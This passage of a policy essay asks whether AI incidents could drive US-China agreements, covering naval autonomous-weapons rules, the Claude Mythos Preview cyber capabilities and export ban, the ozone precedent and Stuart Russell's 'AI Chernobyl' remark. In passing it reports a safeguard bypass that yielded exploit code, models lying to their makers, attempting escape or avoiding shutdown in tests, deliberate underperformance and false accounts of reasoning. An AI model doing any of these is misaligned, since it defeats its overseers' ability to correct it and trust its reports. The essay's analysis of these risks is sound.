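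Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, proposed an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the 1972 rules. States would agree in advance on basic guidelines for autonomous systems, ways to share information about them, and a procedure for handling accidents that lets both sides back down. The agreement would also set a minimum standard of responsibility, so a government could not simply blame the machine. Kahn argued for starting early, while militaries were still deciding how to use the technology and could adapt to rules.

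The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that, after an expert workshop, one participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all previous years. CNAS (2024) then drafted specific wording for measures between the United States and China and tested the options in a simulated crisis.

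The 1972 rules could be adapted to uncrewed vessels in roughly the following way.

| 1972 rule | Possible version for uncrewed vessels | Could the other navy check it at sea? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep well clear | Keep a fixed minimum distance | Yes |
| No mock attacks | No aiming weapons or targeting radar at the other side's ships in peacetime | Mostly |
| Signal intentions | Show by light or radio that the vessel has no crew, and answer a call to turn away | Yes |
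| Exchange information on incidents | Report an unordered shot within an hour and preserve the records | Only in part |
| No equivalent | A person must approve every shot | No |

The fixed distance would be a change from 1972, when the Soviet Union wanted exact distances and the United States preferred to rely on captains' judgement. Software handles a number more reliably than a phrase like "well clear". But a rival would know exactly how close it could come without breaking the rule.

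A rule requiring human approval is the hardest to check, because from outside, a shot that an officer approved looks the same as one that a program chose. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that several characteristics of AI make it difficult to control by agreement, and the problem of checking human approval is a clear example. An agreement on visible conduct, such as keeping vessels at a safe distance, avoids much of this difficulty because compliance doesn't depend on the software inside them.

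### What the United States and China have said

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment with no inspections. It would do nothing to prevent the first missile launch in this scenario, but it could make nuclear escalation a little less likely.

The second statement concerns communication. In September 2026 the US and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The governments announced it alongside their separate civilian channel for AI incidents. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed further channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold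 Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry said the purpose was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Neither of the last two reports mentions AI.

*США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, attributes slow progress on a US-China memorandum to prevent military incidents to disagreements inside the American administration. By early December, there was no public indication that the two sides had signed it. Intending to conclude a memorandum doesn't bind either side, though the finished text might.

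The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 comes closest to the scenario, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in two ways. He told CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", AsiaOne reports. The Chinese vessel's missile would clearly violate the first version, but China could reply that one shot from a patrol vessel was not a major action under the second.

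China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It quotes no military rule and reports only that Xi wanted both countries to always keep AI under human control. The understanding is therefore at most a political commitment. It also would not have prevented the Iran Air disaster, because the captain of the Vincennes was fully involved in the decision to fire.

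The United States also leads a broader declaration on military AI, which 31 countries had joined by late 2023. It calls for safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior", according to CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*. The declaration is not legally binding, and China has not joined.

### Would a clash lead to an agreement?

One reason to expect an agreement is that neither Washington nor Beijing wants a program's misreading of a ship's turn to escalate into war. Neither can prevent this alone, because even a navy with perfect software could be hit by a rival's mistake. Rules of conduct would still let both build the weapons they want. The two militaries already meet on maritime safety, so they would not need a new organisation, and wording for the rules has already been proposed.

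Autonomous vessels could make restraint easier. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force up the Soviet submarine B-59. By Leys's account, its exhausted officers thought they were under attack and considered firing a nuclear torpedo, but the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. An uncrewed vessel has no officer aboard who could refuse to fire, but it also has no frightened crew to protect, so a navy could set it to absorb a first hit without shooting back. Leys argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons might improve compliance with the law on self-defence and help prevent unintended escalation. Two navies could promise each other this restraint without revealing any code, although each would worry that the other might sink its vessels without consequences.

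National anger is the most immediate obstacle. After a Chinese missile had killed nine people, an American president who proposed the same rules for both navies would seem to be accepting part of the blame. Congress would more likely demand sanctions, more patrols and a faster weapons programme. The closest real case, the collision of April 2001, is discouraging. It killed a Chinese pilot, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Each government blamed the other. They settled the crisis with a carefully worded American letter of regret, but did not adopt their rules for encounters at sea until 13 years later.

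Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to rules of conduct than to an investigation. China could keep its vessels at a distance without explaining their software, but it could not prove why one had fired without doing so. An agreement could also make malfunction a more useful excuse if it treated accidents leniently and let each government decide what counted as one. Negotiators could reduce this risk by making a vessel's owner pay for any damage it caused, regardless of intent. The families' claims could then be settled without proof of a malfunction, though governments would still need to judge whether there had been one when deciding whether to retaliate.

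The most likely result within a year of a fatal clash is a non-binding memorandum with a faster telephone link and some rules on distance. A binding agreement is plausible later, especially if both countries' vessels had caused accidents in the meantime. Several near-misses with faults on each side might make one more likely than a single deadly shot would, because the two navies could then exchange promises as equals, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1972. Either agreement would cover the behaviour of ships and aircraft, not the training of frontier models, and would be acceptable in large part because its scope is so narrow.

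## Claude Mythos Preview: a danger shown without victims

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at attacking software for general release, and offered it to selected defenders instead. A terrorist attack, a financial crash or a naval clash would put pressure on governments because of the people it hurt, but this warning shot hurt nobody. It was not really a near-miss either, since no attack had come close to happening. If a demonstration could move states as far as Chernobyl did, they could agree on limits before anyone died. Finance ministers took this one seriously within days. By mid-June, however, the United States had responded by cutting foreigners off from two newer Anthropic models, and no talks on shared limits had begun.

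### What Anthropic showed

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in or cause damage. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could do both, mostly without human guidance. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine.

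For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the description, because the description itself would have helped attackers. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing one letter of the document gives a different code. Once the software's makers had fixed a flaw, Anthropic could release the description, and anyone could compute its hash and confirm that the description dated from April. Outsiders could therefore check the claims eventually, but not in the weeks when ministers were deciding how to react.

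Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. By June these partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and about 150 more organisations were joining them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### How much of the danger was real

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because some testers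 had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several tests were too easy to reveal a difference.

The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use, so defenders were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

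Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed the attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had ever completed it.

The danger was therefore real, but it was hard to explain to a minister in a sentence, and alarm faded before the best evidence arrived. On 20 May, three weeks before Epoch AI's review, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security specialists thought the reaction was overblown.

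### Finance ministries, allies and China

Financial officials reacted first. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The next week, finance ministers and central bankers discussed the model at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings in Washington. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, compared it with the Strait of Hormuz, then at the centre of an energy crisis. He told the BBC, in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline, that everyone at least knew where the strait was, whereas Mythos was "an unknown, unknown".

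At a meeting of G7 finance chiefs that week, some officials raised the idea of an international framework for governing AI, because no country could deal with the risk alone. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says there was support for exploring it but no clear way forward. China is not in the G7. It is in the Financial Stability Board, but that body has mostly left cyber risks alone because some members do not want to share details with China. The officials who could discuss the danger frankly were therefore meeting without China, one of the two countries whose agreement any limit on frontier models would need.

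The Financial Stability Board (FSB) later took up the subject. In May, Anthropic was preparing to brief FSB members at the request of the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Mythos AI raises banking cyber risk concerns* (2026). In August, Bailey appealed to the G20 for safe model release in the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), but his appeal created no obligations.

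Most allies first wanted access to the model. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes governments and large companies around the world "clamoring" for access so that they could prepare for attackers with similar tools. European officials in Washington planned to press their American counterparts to share what they knew. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the call as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such abilities out of hostile hands. A government that believes this will put its effort into stronger defences, and has less reason to negotiate over who may build the models.

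China's reaction is harder to trace. Anthropic did not offer its models in China and had barred Chinese-owned companies from using them since 2025, so Beijing had no authorised way to test Mythos Preview. China is not known to have proposed any shared limit in response to the model. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent described a protocol against misuse by outsiders. That fits the worry Mythos Preview had raised, but neither government is known to have given the model as its reason, and the protocol would have left both governments free to use such models.

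### From a voluntary order to an export ban

By early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. A draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Donald Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

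The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary procedure through which a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government early access and help it choose which organisations get the model next. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. It also directs agencies to strengthen the defences of government networks and to help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain better tools. It does not instruct anyone to seek an agreement with another country.

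On 9 June Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview that share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected defenders. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Citizens of allied countries also lost access, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

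The reason for the order is disputed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could do the same. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior administration official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* contains a third explanation, that the administration was continuing a long feud with the company over military use of Claude. The government had not published the order when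 Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it, so outsiders had little evidence for judging these accounts.

Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The administration had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In mid-October it was still unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner,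 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### Why control stayed national

Unlike nuclear fallout, a model that finds software flaws is useful to its owner, who can repair its own networks before others can repair theirs and can also break into other countries' networks. Anthropic drew a competitive lesson from its own demonstration, writing in April that the arrival of such abilities was another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology." A government that accepts this will want to keep the model away from rivals, and it would lose its lead under a treaty limiting such models.

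The US government could also act alone, because the company was American and export law let the Commerce Department stop foreign access with a letter. China could hardly have objected to losing access, because it had never had any.

But exclusive control is useful only while it lasts. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the June ban was hard to sustain because similar abilities were available elsewhere. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a model on the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview's exploits about seven months later. Once criminals in many countries can download an equivalent model, American and Chinese hospitals face the same attackers and the two governments have more reason to cooperate, but by then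 it may be too late to limit that ability.

### What was ready for the ozone hole

Governments have sometimes acted on a measured danger before anyone could identify its victims. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In May 1985 three British scientists reported that the springtime ozone layer above their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required parties to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

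Governments had already adopted a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, two months before the British report. It limited no chemicals, but it provided for protocols, and the conference that adopted it had also asked for talks on a CFC protocol, to finish in 1987 if possible.

DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it said it could supply substitutes within about five years if rules created a market for them. An international limit then suited DuPont better than American rules that did not bind its foreign competitors.

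Anyone with the right instrument could check the data, and stations around the world had operated the type of ground instrument the British team used since the 1950s. In 1984, a Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had presented low readings from another Antarctic station. American scientists rechecked their satellite records and found the hole in them too, covering an area larger than the United States.

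| | Ozone layer, 1985–87 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing agreement | A framework convention and a request for a protocol | No treaty covering frontier models in both the United States and China |
| Substitute | Other chemicals, expected within years | None, since the same skill repairs software and attacks it |
| Evidence | Ground stations and satellites | Tests by Anthropic and those it admitted |
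| Military value | Very little | High |

It is less certain that the hole caused the protocol. The request for talks came before news of the hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole played no part in the negotiations because nobody had yet explained it. Public alarm may still have made delay harder to defend. The hole had a clearer effect on later limits. In autumn 1987, research flights from Chile found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine compounds rose, which tied the hole to CFCs. In 1990, governments that had agreed only to halve CFCs agreed to eliminate them by 2000.

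### Why near-misses persuade less than harm

When a danger passes without damage, people often conclude that they were safe. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm that had a 40 percent chance of wrecking its wheels. Half of them learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others. Both groups knew the odds, so the earlier luck had made the first group more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it.

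Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people took more risks after a near-miss that looked like a disaster avoided, but took more precautions after one that looked like a disaster that had almost happened. Accounts of the same storm could have either effect, depending on whether they included a sign of how close the damage had come.

These experiments tested individuals, who, unlike governments, have no intelligence agencies to advise them. Companies are a closer comparison. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that the airlines became safer after accidents, including those of other airlines. The airlines also improved after near-misses with obvious dangers, but not after those without clear warning signs.

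Mythos Preview looked like a disaster avoided. Defenders received it first and repaired flaws, and the feared wave of attacks did not follow in the first month. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may have been small, and a minister who had been sceptical in April could choose the second explanation. The Hugging Face breach three months later was better evidence of how close a disaster had come, because the agents had broken into another company.

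### Making a demonstration persuasive

Independent replication would help most to persuade sceptics at home. Britain's institute repeated part of Anthropic's work, but its results reached the public alongside comparisons that used an older version of the model. Developers could avoid this confusion by giving several institutes the same version before an announcement, with enough time to publish together.

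A rival government is unlikely to trust an institute in a country allied with the other side, so American and Chinese specialists would have to watch the same tests. A third country could build a simulated network with invented flaws, and the developer could run its model there without handing over the weights. Neither side would learn of a real weakness in anyone's software, but each would learn roughly how capable the other's model was, which is a serious objection. A developer could also hold back its best model or instruct it to underperform. This matters less in a demonstration meant to reveal a danger, because nobody can fake a successful attack in front of observers who built the network.

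Governments also need to say beforehand what result would count as dangerous. The American threshold is classified, so Beijing cannot know whether a model has crossed it. Suppose both governments had agreed in 2025 to notify each other when a model completed a certain simulated attack at least 30 percent of the time. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts would have seemed to meet that threshold, but with so few attempts its true success rate could have been from about 7 to 65 percent. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the range to between 21 and 40 percent. The agreement would have to specify the number of attempts, the success rate, and how to treat a borderline result.

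Any fixed threshold would also soon be out of date. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Britain's institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded the faster trend, according to the same article. Governments took 28 months to go from the report of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol. In that time, abilities that double every eight months grow about elevenfold, and abilities that double every 4.7 months grow about sixtyfold. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution, because a two-thirds vote of its parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them without a new ratification. The United States and China would probably each insist on a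 veto over any such change to an AI agreement.

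## Whether to count on an "AI Chernobyl"

The demonstration of Claude Mythos Preview did not lead to talks on shared limits. According to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, the head of at least one major AI company thinks only a real disaster would do more. Russell says this chief executive told him privately that the outlook was grim. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes Russell as saying "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate.

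Russell had told the same story in October 2025 to John Sherman, a former journalist who hosts The AI Risk Network's podcast about human extinction, *For Humanity*. In announcing the episode, the network wrote that the executive believed "only a catastrophic warning shot could wake up the world in time."

The remark is second-hand, and Russell did not name the executive. It is also vague about what governments would do, since "regulate" could mean domestic rules, as after Three Mile Island. Even the first treaties after Chernobyl put no limits on reactors.

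Russell doesn't share the executive's hope. "Don't wait for Chernobyl," he told a conference in Singapore, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*.

Wilkinson and colleagues are more careful. They don't consider a crisis desirable, but they think binding limits on frontier AI are nearly impossible under present conditions and that a crisis may be the only chance to get them. That chance would be brief, because attention moves on and opponents of change regroup. They therefore want governments to give national AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, under conditions defined in advance and with democratic oversight. Unlike the executive's version, this gives governments work to do before a disaster.

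### Who would explain the disaster

Many people would interpret an AI disaster to fit what they already believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt frontier AI development, argue this in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are most afraid of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They think a superintelligence that turned against humanity would not make a clumsy mistake first, so a disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a weaker system. Developers could then deny that the disaster was evidence about superintelligence.

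Their example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. Developers might respond that the danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, developers might say that a more intelligent model would have detected the trick. Something similar has already happened on a small scale, when Anthropic concluded from its own demonstration of Mythos Preview that the United States and its allies needed to stay ahead.

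Yudkowsky and Soares also cite COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some specialists had warned about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Nobody has ruled out that a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of this should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. By August 2025 governments had not agreed on such a ban, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the work. The example holds whichever account of the origin is right. But the dispute over the origin also gave governments an excuse not to act, which they would not have if a developer's records plainly showed what an AI system had done.

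The best reply comes from Yudkowsky and Soares themselves. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opening. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor disaster in the same way, even one caused by a much weaker AI. The precedent is uncomfortable because preparation helps people get bad policies as well as good ones, and the case for invading Iraq relied on weapons that did not exist.

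### How far a disaster would move sceptics

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examines how much a disaster would change the minds of people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity. The researchers brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting events, and the other eleven were specialists worried about AI. All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They then gave new estimates on the assumption that a particular event had happened by 2030.

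| Event by 2030 | Time suggested for the forecast | Sceptics' median if it happens | Worried group's median if it happens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 32% |
| Two AI disasters, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 37% |
| The same two disasters | 1 hour | 1.3% | 17% |
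| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1 hour | 1.0% | 25% |

If the event did not happen, the sceptics' median was about 0.10 percent in every case and the worried group's was 22 to 23 percent. The figure of 0.25 percent comes from the question about 10,000 deaths, though some online discussions of the study attach it to a disaster with 100,000. The question about 100,000 deaths described two disasters within three years of each other, and damage could count instead of deaths, so two very expensive failures that killed nobody would have qualified.

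The answers were unstable. On the question about two disasters, the sceptics' figure was four times as high when they spent an hour on it as when they spent ten minutes. The worried group's estimate rose in the short version and fell in the long one, where individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Each group had eleven people, so a few changes of mind could move a median a long way.

Rosenberg and colleagues also did not ask participants whether they would support a treaty. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25 percent chance, since both were far too high. Somebody with that view could support strict limits on AI after a disaster even if the disaster hardly changed their estimate of the risk. The same sceptic thought that a limited disaster might lower the risk if it caused enough alarm. A small increase in sceptics' estimates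 could therefore mean that the disaster would barely worry them, or that they expected governments to respond well to it. The researchers believe most participants took such responses into account, so their figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Worried participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered theirs during the study because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. None of the participants was answering as a minister who had to account for citizens' deaths.

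The last row of the table is the most encouraging. A finding by evaluators, with no victims, would have moved the sceptics almost as far as two disasters would. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but were open to a demonstration of what AI could do in the real world.

### Whether small incidents build pressure or dull it

A demonstration or a minor accident could also make people less attentive to the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and people were mostly indifferent. The attempts were rare and happened in artificial situations. If models get slightly better at escaping each year, no single attempt will seem like news. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed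 in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. People had good reason to dismiss that alarm, but dismissing it may make it harder for them to take a later, better-founded one seriously.

Small incidents can instead lead to institutions that are useful after the next one. According to The Option Space, a newsletter that examined several historical warning shots, American nuclear companies set up an inspection body after Three Mile Island, and it became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl. The association is voluntary, but it gave operators in rival countries a way to review one another's plants.

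A run of incidents over the summer of 2026 did not dull public attention to AI. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI systems behave as intended, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Fortune (2026) called it the first time a warning about AI had truly gone mainstream.

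The public paid attention without a disaster, so one isn't necessary for that. Getting commitments from governments has been harder, as the vague results of that autumn's talks between the United States and China show.

### Laws made in a panic

Russell worries that the public would react too strongly. He told the Singapore conference that after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, people would say "shut it down", and the trillions of dollars invested in AI would go to waste. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome a shutdown, but they expect a weak or misdirected response. Both forecasts are reasons to act before a disaster, though they differ on how the public would behave.

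The fall in reactor construction after Three Mile Island gives Russell some support. But that kind of backlash stays within the countries where it happens. If Americans forced US laboratories to close, Chinese ones could continue, and the US government would probably face pressure to continue military projects in secret. If the disaster looked like China's fault, American politicians might demand faster development instead of a shutdown.

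Hasty laws can also outlast the emergency. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks. Congress set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen permanent in 2006.

The usual answer to this objection is to write the rules before a crisis, so that officials have something better to adopt in a panic. A prepared treaty could also require governments to review it after a few years. The Patriot Act suggests that an expiry date alone is weak protection, because legislators may renew a bad rule rather than risk being blamed for the next attack.

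### Waiting for a disaster and wishing for one

Anyone who thinks a disaster will bring regulation has an excuse to do little until then. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that even their own alarm could have this effect, if people assume a better one will come later. The excuse is especially convenient for a chief executive, who can keep building AI while expecting governments to step in eventually.

People who expect a disaster can prepare for it rather than wait, as engineers in Tokyo do by strengthening buildings against earthquakes. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar preparation for AI, and some of it would be useful even if no crisis came. An institute with good tests and trained staff could help prevent an accident as well as respond to one.

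There is also the moral objection that nobody should hope for an event that would kill thousands of people who had no say in it. The executive could answer that he was comparing outcomes, not wishing for one. Someone who believes the alternative is extinction can think a smaller disaster is the better outcome without wanting anyone to die.

That answer works only if there are no other options, and the head of an AI company has more than most people. He could slow his own company's work, disclose its accidents or publicly call for a treaty. Russell told NDTV that leading chief executives privately say they wish they could stop, but that only Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said so in public. The belief would do damage if it led a company to relax its safeguards, or led campaigners to oppose modest rules for fear of postponing the disaster.

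### Do moderate disasters come before unrecoverable ones?

Counting on an AI Chernobyl also assumes that humanity could recover from the first great disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it could. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence, they write, does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. A system might look harmless until it was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Recovery could also become impossible some time before anyone was hurt, for example if a model had secretly copied itself to computers around the world. A severe pandemic could have a similar result if it kept governments too busy to restrain AI.

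The sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues expected more warning than this. Many argued that killing every human is extremely difficult and would require a long series of things to go wrong, which would give people time to notice and react. Some accidents and attacks also need only a weak system. A faulty model could shut down a power grid, or terrorists could use a model to plan an attack, long before any AI could defeat humanity.

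Both sides may be right about different dangers. Moderate disasters seem likely to come first where people misuse AI or rely on it carelessly, but this is less certain where an AI system deliberately hides what it can do. A moderate disaster would therefore be less useful to people who fear superintelligence, because a terrorist attack using AI would mainly lead governments to restrict access to dangerous models rather than limit the development of better ones.

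A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose that serious AI disasters keep happening until one of them either leads to an effective agreement or is unrecoverable. The table gives the chance that the agreement comes first.

| | Unprepared governments: one moderate disaster in three leads to an agreement | Prepared governments: two in three do |
|---|---:|---:|
| One disaster in five is unrecoverable | 57% | 73% |
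| One disaster in two is unrecoverable | 25% | 40% |

Preparation helps in both rows, but even in the best case humanity would lose more than a quarter of the time. The calculation also leaves out the people killed in the moderate disasters and assumes the odds stay the same each time. If AI became more dangerous between disasters, humanity's chances would be worse.

Future incidents will give some evidence about who is right. If failures do steadily more harm as models improve, moderate disasters will probably come before the worst ones. If failures stay mostly harmless while models get better at hiding their reasoning, it will be harder to count on a warning. The events of 2026 partly fit both patterns. OpenAI's agents did real but limited damage, and insiders reported that the most advanced models sometimes gave false accounts of their own reasoning.

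### Can states agree without a disaster?

Nobody needs to count on a disaster if governments can reach a binding agreement without one. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments can do this for frontier AI, but accept that limited cooperation is possible on narrow subjects.

Governments have sometimes reached binding agreements before any major disaster. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases and weapons tests on the continent, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The Option Space cites both treaties as examples, but expects AI to be harder because countries are competing over it and increasingly treat it as a matter of national security. Neither treaty required the superpowers to give up much they wanted. For example, missiles on the ground were cheaper and more reliable than bombs in orbit.

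The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better precedent. Both superpowers had built biological weapons, and they agreed to ban the whole category without a catastrophe prompting them. But the convention had no inspections to check compliance, and the Soviet Union cheated.

Participants in the 2023 study also forecast whether, by 2030, the United States and China would both belong to an international organisation that promoted AI safety standards and checked members' compliance. To count, the organisation needed a budget of at least $20 million and leaders who understood the risk of extinction. The sceptics' median was 15 percent and the worried group's was 25 percent. Their medians for an AI disaster with more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage were lower, at 3 and 17 percent.

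In both groups, the median forecast was higher for such an organisation than for a disaster of that size. At least some people in each group must therefore have thought that the two countries could create the organisation without such a disaster, though perhaps after a smaller incident. If everyone had thought the disaster was necessary, consistent forecasts would have rated the organisation as no more likely than the disaster, and so would the medians.

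Both groups thought an enforced international pause of at least six months in AI research was much less likely, with the sceptics giving it a 3 percent chance by 2030 and the worried group 5 percent. The lower forecasts make sense because a country can join a standards organisation and keep its lead, but a pause would require it to stop while ahead and trust its rivals to stop too.
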